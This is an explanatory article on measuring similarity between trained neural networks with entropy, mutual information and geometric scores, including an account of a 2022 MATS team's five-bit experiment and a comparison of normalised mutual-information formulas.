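# Comparing trained neural networks with entropy and mutual information

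## What it takes to compare two networks by the information they share

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each result and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the activations of that layer's neurons, one per neuron, and they are the input to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network does its task well enough.

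Two networks that start from different random weights can end up equally good at the same task. Whether they also work the same way internally is a question for interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. The answer matters to anyone who has worked out how one network functions and hopes the explanation applies to another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked whether networks with the same architecture but different starting weights learn similar representations. Comparing outputs is not enough to answer this, because two models with similar outputs may still have dissimilar intermediate activations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

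### Why the weights cannot be compared directly

The obvious approach is to subtract one network's weights from the other's, entry by entry. It fails because the neurons of a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) have no fixed order. Take a network with a single input x, two hidden neurons and the output

3·relu(2x − 1) + 5·relu(4 − x),

where relu replaces a negative number by zero. Swap the two neurons, each with its own weights and bias, and the output becomes 5·relu(4 − x) + 3·relu(2x − 1). The function is the same, yet the incoming weights have gone from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the outgoing ones from (3, 5) to (5, 3).

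*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general rule. If P reorders the neurons of a layer and Q reorders those of the layer before it, the new weights and biases are

W̃ = P W Qᵀ and b̃ = P b,

and the network still computes the same function, provided that the inputs and outputs keep their places. Ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 orderings. One remedy is to search for the ordering that brings two networks closest together before comparing them, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) does.

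Other changes besides reordering also leave a network's function exactly the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) list several for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. With ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. One can also split a neuron into copies that together contribute what the original did, or add a group of neurons whose contributions cancel.

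Most comparisons therefore start from activations. Klabunde and colleagues define a representation as a table R with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of D neurons. Both networks receive the same N inputs, so the rows of their tables correspond, but the columns do not. The tables may also have different numbers of columns.

### Entropy, joint entropy and mutual information

Draw one of the N inputs at random. Let X be the row of activations that it produces in the first network and Y the row that it produces in the second. On a finite set of inputs X can take only finitely many values, so each value x has a probability p(x), and the entropy of X is

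H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

The entropy of X is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) describes entropy as the average number of yes-or-no divisions needed to tell the values of X apart, an interpretation that suits networks well.

The joint entropy H(X,Y) is the same sum taken over pairs of values, with p(x,y) in place of p(x). The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average number of bits still needed for Y once X is known, which makes H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). Mutual information is the saving that knowledge of X brings:

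I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Substituting one equation into the other gives the identity on which much of what follows depends:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y).

Adding the two entropies counts the shared bits twice, so the last term subtracts one copy. The identity also shows that mutual information is symmetric in X and Y.

### A layer as a grouping of inputs

A trained network is normally deterministic, so the only randomness in X comes from the draw of the input. A layer sorts the N inputs into groups by their activations, and inputs with identical activations are indistinguishable from that layer onwards. If all inputs are equally likely, a group of n inputs has probability n/N and contributes (n/N) log₂(N/n) bits. The sum over all groups is the entropy of the grouping, which is also the entropy of the layer.

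Suppose that the input consists of three bits, with all eight combinations equally likely. The input has an entropy of 3 bits. A layer that keeps the first two bits and drops the third forms four groups of two:

{000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101}, {110, 111}.

Each group has probability 1/4, so H(X) = 2 bits. Groups can differ in size. A single neuron that is active only for 111 splits the inputs into a group of one and a group of seven, and its entropy is about 0.54 bits.

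If a layer of a second network keeps the second and third bits, then H(Y) = 2 bits as well. The joint grouping puts two inputs together only if both layers merge them. Here the layers never merge the same pair, because together they keep all three bits. The joint entropy is therefore 3 bits, and I(X;Y) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, which is the middle bit that both layers keep. The information ratio is mutual information divided by joint entropy, or 1/3 for this pair of layers.

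The probabilities in these formulas depend on which inputs the experimenter chooses. With only the four inputs that begin with 1, the first layer's entropy drops to 1 bit because its first neuron becomes constant. The joint entropy drops to 2 bits and the mutual information stays at 1 bit, so the ratio rises to 1/2 even though neither network has changed.

Groupings can also be ordered by how finely they divide the possible cases. *Generalised Measures of Multivariate Information Content* describes a variable with a finer grouping as richer. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, a later layer can merge groups but cannot separate inputs that an earlier layer has merged, so entropy cannot rise with depth.

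### What a score leaves out of account

The order of neurons is arbitrary, so a useful score should not depend on it. The invariance class of a measure is the set of transformations that leave its score unchanged. In symbols, a measure m is invariant to a set of transformations if m(R, S) = m(φ(R), ψ(S)) for all tables R and S and for every φ and ψ in the set. Choosing this set means deciding which differences between networks the measure should ignore. The table below lists the usual candidates from narrowest to widest, and each row includes the transformations in the rows above it.

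| Transformation | Effect on the table R | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of neurons | R → RP | Every column, in a new place |
| Rotation (reflections included) | R → RQ, with QᵀQ = I | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | R → aRQ, with a > 0 | Angles, and ratios of distances |
| Invertible linear map | R → RA, with A invertible | Whatever a linear readout can compute |
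| Any bijection | Each row r → h(r), with h one-to-one | Which inputs have the same activations |

Many measures also disregard a constant shift of all rows, usually because the first step of the calculation subtracts each column's mean.

Researchers disagree about how far down the table to go. The argument for including invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. If the activations are multiplied by A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the output does not change. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but would stop at rotation with uniform scaling. They prove that a measure invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as inputs, and real layers are often that wide. They also note that gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to linear transformations. Separately trained networks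 tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, and a measure that ignores how much they vary in each direction misses that agreement.

Mutual information sits at the bottom of the table. For discrete variables the proof takes two lines. Let f and g be bijections:

1. f only renames the values of X and leaves their probabilities alone, so H(f(X)) = H(X); likewise H(g(Y)) = H(Y), and H(f(X),g(Y)) = H(X,Y), because (x,y) → (f(x),g(y)) is also a bijection.
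2. Therefore I(f(X);g(Y)) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = I(X;Y).

The idea goes back to a little-known 1953 article by Claude Shannon. According to *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024), the article treats the information in a variable as what all its reversible encodings have in common. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives the corresponding result for continuous variables, with smooth invertible maps in place of reversible encodings.

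This invariance is attractive for comparing networks because it covers every reordering, rotation and rescaling at once, but it also leads to the main objection. If two layers both keep all N inputs distinct, their outputs correspond one to one, and their mutual information is at its maximum regardless of what either layer has learned. Kornblith and colleagues judged mutual information "not useful" for comparing representations, partly because any two layers of a fully invertible network share the entire entropy of the input.

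### Three geometric measures

Researchers most often use other measures, which depend on distances and angles and are therefore invariant to a narrower class of transformations. In the formulas below, R and S are two representations whose columns each have mean zero, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two N-by-N matrices, each of which records how similar every input is to every other within one network. If inner products serve as the similarity, the score is

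CKA(R,S) = ‖SᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖SᵀS‖).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1 and is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. Different versions of CKA use different similarity functions, called kernels. Its numerator is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic for testing whether two variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues stress that this statistic is not an estimate of mutual information.

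*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that characterises a brain region or a model by the matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. To compare two systems, the analyst correlates the entries of their matrices, which avoids having to match neurons in one system to neurons in the other. The analyst chooses the distance and correlation measures, and the invariance class depends on those choices.

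Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one representation onto the other as closely as possible:

d(R,S) = min ‖RQ − S‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

Lower values mean greater similarity. The minimum has a closed form, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows that the result is a true metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. It is invariant to rotation, and scaling both tables to the same norm first also makes it invariant to uniform scaling.

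The three-bit example shows the difference from mutual information. The bits a, b and c each take the value +1 or −1. The first network's neurons carry (a, b) and the second's carry (b, c). Recoding the first network's layer as (a, ab), where ab is the product of a and b, is a bijection because multiplying ab by a gives b back, but it is not a linear map. RSA here uses squared distances and the ordinary Pearson correlation.

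| Measure | (a, b) against (b, c) | (a, ab) against (b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| CKA, inner products | 0.5 | 0 |
| RSA | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Procrustes distance, unscaled | 4 | 5.66 |

The recoding preserves the bit b, so the mutual information still includes it in full. But no linear combination of the recoded neurons correlates with b, so CKA falls to zero. Which measure is right depends on whether the comparison should count information that a later layer would need a nonlinear step to recover.

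Geometric similarity is also an unreliable guide to whether two networks compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues trained small relu networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The solutions fell into two families that compute different functions, which might explain why the similarity matrices of networks from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. But near-zero correlations also turned up between wider networks that compute exactly the same function, while some networks with different functions had highly correlated matrices. These mismatches come from adding a neuron with outgoing weights of zero, copying it and scaling up the copies, which then dominate the similarity matrix but have no effect on the output.

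Mutual information is unaffected by some of these changes. Copying a neuron, or multiplying its activation by a nonzero constant, is a one-to-one change to the layer's activations, so it leaves every entropy the same. But if a new neuron's activation differs between two inputs that previously produced identical activations in the layer, adding it separates those inputs and raises the layer's entropy, even though nothing downstream depends on the neuron.

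## Mutual information divided by joint entropy in networks trained on five-bit inputs

In July 2022, a team of three tried to measure whether two trained networks work the same way internally by dividing the mutual information between a layer of one and a layer of the other by the layers' joint entropy. The experiment was small and its results were inconclusive, but the networks had only 32 possible inputs, so it is easy to work out by hand what affects the score.

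The team belonged to a training programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. LessWrong's *MATS Program* describes it as a seminar and independent research programme that offers scholars talks, workshops and mentorship. In 2022 it was called SERI MATS. The announcement, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), set out four weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a two-week "research sprint" with an established researcher from 4 to 15 July. John Wentworth mentored this team, whose account of the results is dated 24 July on LessWrong.

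### The question behind the experiment

Wentworth gave all his teams the same intuitive argument to make precise. A network that reproduces its training data has to store the relevant information in its weights. If it compresses the data, it needs fewer weights to store them, and the other weights can vary without much effect on the loss, the number that training minimizes. Compressed solutions should therefore fill broad regions in the space of possible weights, and training should be more likely to end up in those regions. Wentworth asked for definitions that someone could check in a trained network, apply to other systems such as living organisms, and use in a mathematical proof.

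Another of his teams worked directly on the argument for eight days and reported some progress in *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, though probably nothing new to people who had studied the area. The team of three chose one part of the assignment, the question of what it means for two settings of a network's weights to "do the same thing" internally.

The team's guiding example was the Rubik's cube. People solve a cube with memorised sequences of turns, and a simple change often converts one method into another. A solver can begin with the yellow face and end with the white one instead of the reverse, or replace every clockwise quarter turn with three anticlockwise ones. The team reasoned that two methods are alike if a simple function translates one into the other. Reordering a network's neurons is a simple translation, so the result should count as the same method. Training a new network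 on the old one's outputs is a complicated translation, and it doesn't guarantee that the two networks work the same way inside.

The team first planned to compute the mutual information between whole networks, reasoning that an invertible translation between the networks would make it as large as their total information. But mutual information is defined for random variables, and two particular trained networks are fixed. The calculation would need a probability distribution over networks, which the team guessed would take several billion networks trained on several trillion tasks. They used activations instead, which vary with the input even when the network stays the same.

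This switch gave up part of the original idea. Three anticlockwise turns leave the cube in the same state as one clockwise turn, so a search for matching states would identify those two methods as alike. But a solver who starts with yellow and one who starts with white are in the same state only at the beginning and the end, and the team saw no particularly simple function relating the states in between. A measure based on matching states can therefore miss the second of the team's two examples. Mutual information also ignores how simple a translation is. A bijection that scrambles the activations beyond recognition counts the same as one that swaps two neurons, although the team had started from the view that only simple translations are sure to preserve a method.

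### When the ratio equals 1

For a layer X of one network and a layer Y of the other, the team defined the total information TI and the information ratio IR as

TI(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y) = H(X,Y),

IR(X,Y) = I(X;Y) / TI(X,Y).

Total information is another name for joint entropy. The team took a ratio of exactly 1 to mean that a bijection links the activations of the two layers. This is correct, and the proof starts by splitting the joint entropy into what the layers share and what each has to itself:

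H(X,Y) = I(X;Y) + H(X|Y) + H(Y|X).

Dividing by the joint entropy and rearranging gives

IR(X,Y) = 1 − [H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)] / H(X,Y).

Neither conditional entropy can be negative, so the ratio reaches 1 only if both are zero. If H(Y|X) = 0, each activation pattern in X occurs with only one pattern in Y, so Y is a function of X. Likewise, if H(X|Y) = 0, X is a function of Y. When both are zero, the two functions are inverses, so they form a bijection between the patterns that occur in X and those that occur in Y. Conversely, if there is a bijection, each layer determines the other, so both conditional entropies are zero and the ratio is 1.

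A ratio of 1 means that both layers merge exactly the same inputs. The proof assumes that the output of at least one layer varies across inputs. If every neuron in both layers outputs zero on every input, which can happen with ReLU, the ratio is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

The team also expected a ratio close to 1 to mean that two layers represent approximately the same state of the computation. This is less certain, because the ratio doesn't depend on which inputs a layer merges. Suppose that all 32 inputs are equally likely, that layer X keeps them all distinct and that layer Y merges one pair. Then H(X) = 5 bits, H(Y) = 4.9375 bits and the ratio is 0.9875, whichever pair Y merges. Merging two inputs with the same correct label does no harm, but if their labels differ, the network containing Y must get at least one of them wrong.

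The main objection to mutual information also applies when the ratio is exactly 1. Two layers that each produce a different activation pattern for each of the 32 inputs have a ratio of 1, even if one network learned to return the first bit and the other learned random labels.

### Why the identity does not select the formula

The team briefly explained that they had tried several measures and chosen the one with "the invariance" H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y).

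This equation is an identity that holds for every pair of discrete variables. It is not an invariance in the usual sense, because it involves no transformation that leaves a score unchanged. It does determine the raw quantity, I(X;Y), from H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y), so a correlation coefficient, for example, could not replace it.

The identity doesn't determine whether to report the mutual information in bits, divide it by the joint entropy, or divide it by the larger of the two entropies. It also doesn't determine how to combine the scores of many layers into one score for a pair of networks.

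The ratio is invariant to bijections of either variable, because they leave every entropy in it unchanged. Raw mutual information is also invariant to them, so this invariance cannot be the reason for dividing by joint entropy.

A better reason to divide is that raw mutual information depends on both how much information two layers keep and how well they agree. Two layers that both keep only the first bit share 1 bit, while two that both keep all five share 5 bits. Each pair agrees perfectly, and dividing by the joint entropy gives 1 for both. This argument supports dividing by something, but not by the joint entropy in particular.

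### The average over all pairs of layers

To compare whole networks, the team averaged the ratio over every possible pairing of a layer from one with a layer from the other. If the first network has layers X₁ to Xₘ and the second has layers Y₁ to Yₙ, the score is

Sim(X,Y) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ IR(Xᵢ,Yⱼ).

The team noted that a network does not necessarily get its highest score when compared with itself, and they were dissatisfied with the measure for that reason. A small example shows how this comes about. Suppose that a network has three layers, of which the first keeps all five input bits, the second keeps three of them and the third keeps one of those three. Each layer is a function of the one before, so for any two layers the mutual information is the smaller entropy and the joint entropy is the larger one. The ratio is simply the smaller entropy divided by the larger. Comparing the network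 with itself gives nine ratios:

| | Layer with 5 bits | Layer with 3 bits | Layer with 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with 5 bits | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Layer with 3 bits | 3/5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Layer with 1 bit | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Column mean | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.511 |

The network's score against itself is the average of the three column means, about 0.585. Its score against a second network whose three layers all keep all five bits is 0.600, because each of those layers contributes the first column. By this measure, the first network is more similar to the second than to itself.

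A network that keeps the same three bits in every layer scores 0.644, which is higher than 0.600, because it repeats the middle column. The score is the mean of the column means for the partner's layers, so the best partner repeats the column with the highest mean. A network compared with itself averages over all of its own columns. It can match the best partner's score only if all of its columns have that highest mean, which is not the case when some layers resemble the rest of the network more than others do.

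The average includes pairs of layers even though nobody would expect them to match. If a network discards information from layer to layer, its first layer should differ from its last, but the score counts that difference as dissimilarity. Averaging only over corresponding layers (first with first, second with second) would give every network a score of 1 against itself, provided that none of its layers is constant. This requires both networks to have the same number of layers, which other ways of matching layers do not.

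### Two tasks and what the plots showed

The team trained networks on two tasks with five-bit sequences as input. The simple task was to return the first bit, and the complex task was to return a bit chosen at random for each sequence and then kept fixed. They expected networks trained on the simple task to learn its structure in many different ways and store little of the data. Random labels have no structure to learn, so they expected networks trained on the complex task to converge on something like a lookup table. They therefore expected the layers of these networks to be more alike than the layers of networks trained on the simple task.

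The number of networks differed from plot to plot:

| Quantity plotted | Networks per task | What the team saw |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between each layer and the input | 200 | A higher minimum on the complex task |
| Mutual information between corresponding layers of different networks | 20 | A slightly higher minimum on the complex task, but messier graphs |
| Network similarity to a single reference network | 30 | No stated conclusion |

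The input fully determines each layer's output, so a layer's mutual information with the input equals the layer's entropy. The plots therefore show how many bits each layer keeps. The team cautiously concluded that networks trained on the simple task have the potential to discard more information.

One would expect this even without the theory about lookup tables. In the simple task, a single neuron in the first layer can copy the first bit, and the network can then discard the other four. A random labelling will usually depend on several bits in combination, and a network that needs more than one layer to compute the label has to carry those bits further. But the label has no more entropy in the complex task than in the simple one. It has 1 bit in the simple task and at most 1 bit in the complex task, or slightly less if the random choice produced unequal numbers of zeros and ones.

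The comparison between different networks is harder to read, because layers that keep more bits are forced to share more. With 32 equally likely inputs, two layers together cannot have a joint entropy above 5 bits. It follows from the identity that

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + H(Y) − 5.

Two layers that each keep 4 bits of the five-bit input must share at least 3 bits, however different the two networks are. For example, if one layer drops only the first bit and the other drops only the fifth, they share exactly 3. Dividing by the joint entropy does not remove this effect, because the ratio for these layers is 3/5, the lowest possible for any pair of 4-bit layers. The team had predicted the higher minimum on the complex task, but higher entropies alone could have produced it.

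Another weakness of the network similarity plots is that all 30 scores for a task depend on the same reference network. If the reference kept all five bits in every layer, each ratio would be the entropy of the other network's layer divided by 5, and the similarity score would be that network's average entropy divided by 5. The score would then measure how much the other network discards and would not indicate whether the two had learned anything in common.

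The team thought that networks trained on the complex task might share a few more bits on average in their final layers, but said they would have to check. They also thought the plots had enough structure to suggest that the measure was capturing something real about the computation. The messier graphs on the complex task were, if anything, evidence against their theory. Overall, they judged the results to be evidence against the theory, and possibly stronger evidence against their own ability to design informative experiments.

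### Activations that are equal within a tolerance

All of these entropies depend on deciding when two inputs have the same activations. A computer stores activations as numbers with many digits, and two inputs that a layer treats alike for all practical purposes may still differ in the last few. The team counted two activation patterns r and s, each with D entries, as equal if their average absolute difference was within 0.00001:

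(1/D) Σₖ |rₖ − sₖ| ≤ 10⁻⁵.

This rule does not sort inputs into groups, because closeness is not transitive: A can be close to B and B close to C while A is not close to C. Take a layer with one neuron whose activations on three inputs are

A = 0, B = 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ and C = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

A and B are equal within the tolerance, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. Calculating entropy requires a probability for each group, so the programmer has to add a further rule to decide the groups. The table below compares some possible rules, treating the three inputs as equally likely. The last column gives the information ratio between this layer and another that clearly separates all three inputs.

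| Rule | Groups | Entropy in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join any inputs connected by a chain of close pairs | {A, B, C} | 0 | 0 |
| Go through A, B, C in order and compare each with the first member of every existing group | {A, B}, {C} | 0.918 | 0.579 |
| Do the same in the order B, A, C | {A, B, C} | 0 | 0 |
| Use bins of width 10⁻⁵ that start at 0 | {A, B}, {C} | 0.918 | 0.579 |
| Shift those bins by half their width | {A}, {B}, {C} | 1.585 | 1 |

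Even with a fixed tolerance, the same two layers can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the activations are grouped. With more inputs, the grouping methods can disagree more. If 32 activations are spaced 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ apart, chaining puts them all into one group with an entropy of 0 bits, even though the first and last differ by almost 25 times the tolerance. Bins that start at the lowest activation give an entropy of 4.56 bits.

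Joint entropy can come out too low if it is computed by joining the activations of the two layers into one list and applying the same test for equality. If the layers are equally wide, the distance between two joined lists is the average of the distances in the two layers. Suppose that two inputs are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart in X and 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ apart in Y. X separates them, but their joined lists are only 0.85 × 10⁻⁵ apart and so count as equal. If these are the only two inputs, H(X) = 1 bit, while H(Y) and H(X,Y) are both 0. The identity then gives 1 bit of mutual information even though Y has zero entropy, and the ratio requires dividing by zero. A true joint entropy is never less than the entropy of either variable. Counting two inputs as equal only when they are close in each layer separately avoids the problem.

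Using a tolerance also removes most of the invariance that made mutual information attractive. Doubling the incoming weights and biases of a relu layer and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles every difference between activations and can push two inputs beyond the tolerance. Rotation also changes the sum of absolute differences. Adding a neuron that always outputs zero raises D, which shrinks the average difference. Of the usual transformations, only reordering the neurons is certain to leave the score unchanged.

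The effect of the tolerance also depends on when training stops. One member of the team gave 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ as examples of the loss below which a network might count as having solved its task. If the loss is a mean squared error, 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a typical output error of about 0.003, around 300 times the tolerance. A network could then answer every input correctly and still give 32 outputs that count as different under the tolerance, so its output layer would have 5 bits of entropy when the task needs only 1. The loss would have to fall to 10⁻¹⁰ for the typical error to be as small as the tolerance.

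The final layers may differ by a few bits. The labels account for at most 1 bit on either task, so a difference that large could only come from variation that the labels do not require. Some of that variation may reflect how the networks work, and some may be error that further training would have removed.

### What the team concluded, and which choices were arbitrary

One member wrote afterwards that the similarity measure "seemed (and turned out to be) arbitrary". That criticism is fairer for the network score than for the ratio. Mutual information follows from the definitions, and a ratio of 1 has an exact meaning, though dividing by joint entropy was one of several reasonable choices. Averaging over all pairs of layers was a poor choice because of its effect when a network is compared with itself.

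The experiment also involved arbitrary choices that a better formula would not have removed, including the size of the tolerance, the rule for turning it into groups and the loss at which training stopped. The same member said the team had set such values more or less at random, although they could be very important when measuring information. Another said the team did not understand its set-up well enough to separate evidence about the theory from the effects of the datasets, architectures, tolerance and number of runs. The range of inputs was less of a problem. With only 32 sequences, an experimenter can use every one, which removes the sampling error that affects most estimates of entropy, but must still decide how likely each sequence is.

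Wentworth had designed his teams to prevent this sort of gap between theory and measurement. *MATS Models* (2022) recommends groups of three: a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who helps the others explain their ideas and writes up the work. The theorist and experimentalist are paired because each needs constant feedback from the other, but the team said they did not have this exchange about approximations. Wentworth also wanted experiments to show enough of the system to make it obvious whether a hypothesis was true, false or confused, but after seeing their plots, the team mostly felt unsure where to go next.

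The team described their underlying mistake as testing a proxy for a theory with a proxy for a result. The theory concerned which translations preserve a method, and they used information content as a proxy for it. The prediction was that networks which do similar things will often pass through similar states, but the experiment tested whether there are more ways to copy a bit than to memorise a table. The team suspected that these substitutions involved more doubtful steps than the theory they were meant to check.

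They next proposed writing several small networks by hand, each computing the same function by a different, fully understood method, so that the right answer would be known beforehand. They would find the inputs that most strongly activated each part of these networks, then feed those inputs to a trained network. The neurons that responded might suggest which method the trained network used. They could then test any proposed measure of similarity on networks whose methods were known to match or differ.

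For this the team chose a version of XOR that accepts values between 0 and 1:

XOR(a,b) = min(max(a,b), 1 − min(a,b)).

For example, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the result is 0.6. They had trained only two networks on this function when the project ended.

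## Formulas that share one invariance and still disagree

The information ratio from the five-bit experiment is one of several scores that combine the entropies of two layers with their joint entropy. Statisticians developed most of the others to compare clusterings, which are divisions of a data set into groups. A layer also divides its inputs into groups, so results about clusterings apply to layers without change.

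The simplest candidate is mutual information itself, in bits. Five more candidates divide it by the smaller of the two entropies, their geometric mean √(H(X)H(Y)), their arithmetic mean, the larger of the two, or the joint entropy. The denominators grow in that order, so for a given pair of layers the score can only fall or stay the same along the list. The remaining candidate is a distance, which is low when two layers are alike. Meilă (2003), in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, defined it as the information lost and gained in changing from one clustering to the other:

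VI(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − I(X;Y).

All seven scores are invariant to bijections, but they differ on which layers are alike, so we cannot use invariance to choose between them. In the table below, the inputs are the 32 five-bit sequences, all equally likely, and each layer keeps only the bits listed.

| Measure | A: bits 1–5 and bits 1–2 | B: bits 1–4 and bits 2–5 | C: bits 1–5 and bit 1 | D: bits 1–3 and bits 3–5 |
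|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by the smaller entropy | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Divided by the geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Divided by the arithmetic mean | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Divided by the larger entropy | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Divided by the joint entropy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Variation of information, in bits | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

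Dividing the mutual information by the smaller entropy gives pair A a perfect score and pair B a much lower one. Dividing it by the joint entropy ranks B above A. Pairs C and D tie on four of the seven measures, but C scores higher when the divisor is the geometric mean of the two entropies, and D scores higher when it is the larger entropy.

Dividing mutual information by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies ranks pairs of layers in the same order as dividing it by their joint entropy. If s is the score with the arithmetic mean, the score with the joint entropy, called the information ratio, is s/(2 − s), which rises whenever s rises. The choice still changes the size of the gaps between scores, so it can affect an average over many pairs of layers.

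### Containment and equality

Two layers cannot share more information than either of them has, so I(X;Y) is at most the smaller entropy. It equals the smaller entropy exactly when the layer with less information is a function of the other. When the denominator is the smaller entropy, a score of 1 therefore means that one layer contains all the information the other has about the input. With any of the four larger denominators, a score of 1 means that both layers contain the same information, so there is a bijection between them.

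Containment is the natural test of whether a large network represents a variable found in a small one, but it is a poor test of whether two networks work alike, because a layer that keeps all 32 inputs distinct contains every other layer. Within one network, each layer is a function of the layers before it, so every pair of layers would score 1 unless one of them is constant. In the five-bit experiment, using the smaller entropy would have given every network a perfect score against itself, but also against any network that kept all five bits in every layer.

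An experimenter can avoid the choice by reporting two fractions, I/H(X) and I/H(Y). Pair A gives 0.4 and 1, which shows that one layer contains all the information in the other, and pair B gives 0.75 for both. Each normalised score in the table combines these two fractions into one number. Dividing I by the smaller entropy gives the higher fraction, dividing by the larger gives the lower, and dividing by the arithmetic mean of the entropies gives the harmonic mean of the fractions.

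Combining the two entropies in one denominator can distort the score when the two groupings have different roles. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, consider the common practice of scoring a clustering algorithm by how well its output matches a known answer. They argue that a symmetric denominator makes the score depend spuriously on the algorithm's output. In tests on popular methods for finding communities in networks of connected items, the usual measure's biases significantly affected which method looked best. The same objection applies to comparing many trained networks with one reference network, where only the reference's entropy stays fixed.

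### Which of the scores are distances

A metric is a distance that is symmetric, never negative, and zero only between things that count as the same. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from X to Y through Z is never shorter than going directly. Here two layers count as the same if they group the inputs in the same way. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, examined the metric and normalisation properties of this family. Each normalised score can be turned into a distance by subtracting it from 1. A small case, in which X keeps only bit 1, Y keeps only bit 2, and Z keeps both, shows that three of the candidates are not metrics.

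| Distance | X to Z | Z to Y | Sum | X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 − I / joint entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − I / larger entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − I / arithmetic mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 − I / geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1 − I / smaller entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three distances make the detour shorter than the direct route, so they are not metrics. The first three pass in every case. For variation of information, the proof rests on the fact that learning Z as well as X cannot take fewer bits than learning X alone:

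H(X|Y) ≤ H(X,Z|Y) ≤ H(X|Z) + H(Z|Y).

Adding the same inequality with X and Y exchanged gives the triangle inequality.

Kraskov, Stögbauer and colleagues (2008), in *Hierarchical Clustering Based on Mutual Information*, prove it for one minus the information ratio, which equals variation of information divided by joint entropy. It is enough to treat one of the two conditional entropies:

1. Write H(X|Y)/H(X,Y) as H(X|Y)/[H(Y) + H(X|Y)]. This fraction grows when H(X|Y) grows.
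2. Replace H(X|Y) by the larger quantity H(X|Z) + H(Z|Y). The denominator becomes H(X|Z) + H(Y,Z), because H(Y) + H(Z|Y) = H(Y,Z).
3. Split the fraction in two and shrink each denominator. It is at least H(X,Z) and at least H(Y,Z), so the total is at most H(X|Z)/H(X,Z) + H(Z|Y)/H(Y,Z).

They also prove that one minus mutual information over the larger entropy is a metric.

The triangle inequality lets an experimenter draw conclusions about pairs that nobody has compared. Two hundred networks form 19,900 pairs, but comparing one network with all the others takes only 199 comparisons. If two layers have information ratios a and b with the same reference layer, their ratio with each other is at least a + b − 1. Two ratios of 0.95 therefore guarantee at least 0.9, two ratios of 0.6 guarantee only 0.2, and two ratios of 0.5 guarantee nothing. The bound also holds for the five-bit experiment's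 average over all pairs of layers, because averaging preserves the inequality, even though a network's distance from itself under that average is not zero. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives no such guarantee, because two layers can each score 1 against a reference and share no information with each other.

### Bits or fractions

Variation of information and the information ratio are computed from the same quantities, but the first is measured in bits and the second is a fraction of the total information. Two layers that each keep a single, different bit are 2 bits apart, and so are the layers of pair B, which have three bits in common. The information ratio is 0 for the first pair and 0.6 for pair B.

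Kraskov and colleagues argue for expressing shared information as a fraction, because a thousand shared bits are a lot if each object has a thousand and very few if each has a million. They tested the normalised distance on the mitochondrial DNA of 34 mammals, using file compression to estimate information. Their method joins the closest pair of sequences, treats the result as a single longer sequence and repeats. The tree grouped all the primates correctly but put the elephant next to the platypus. They considered normalising essential, because longer sequences tend to share more information even when the species are not closely related. Dividing by the larger entropy instead of the joint entropy gave no systematically better results.

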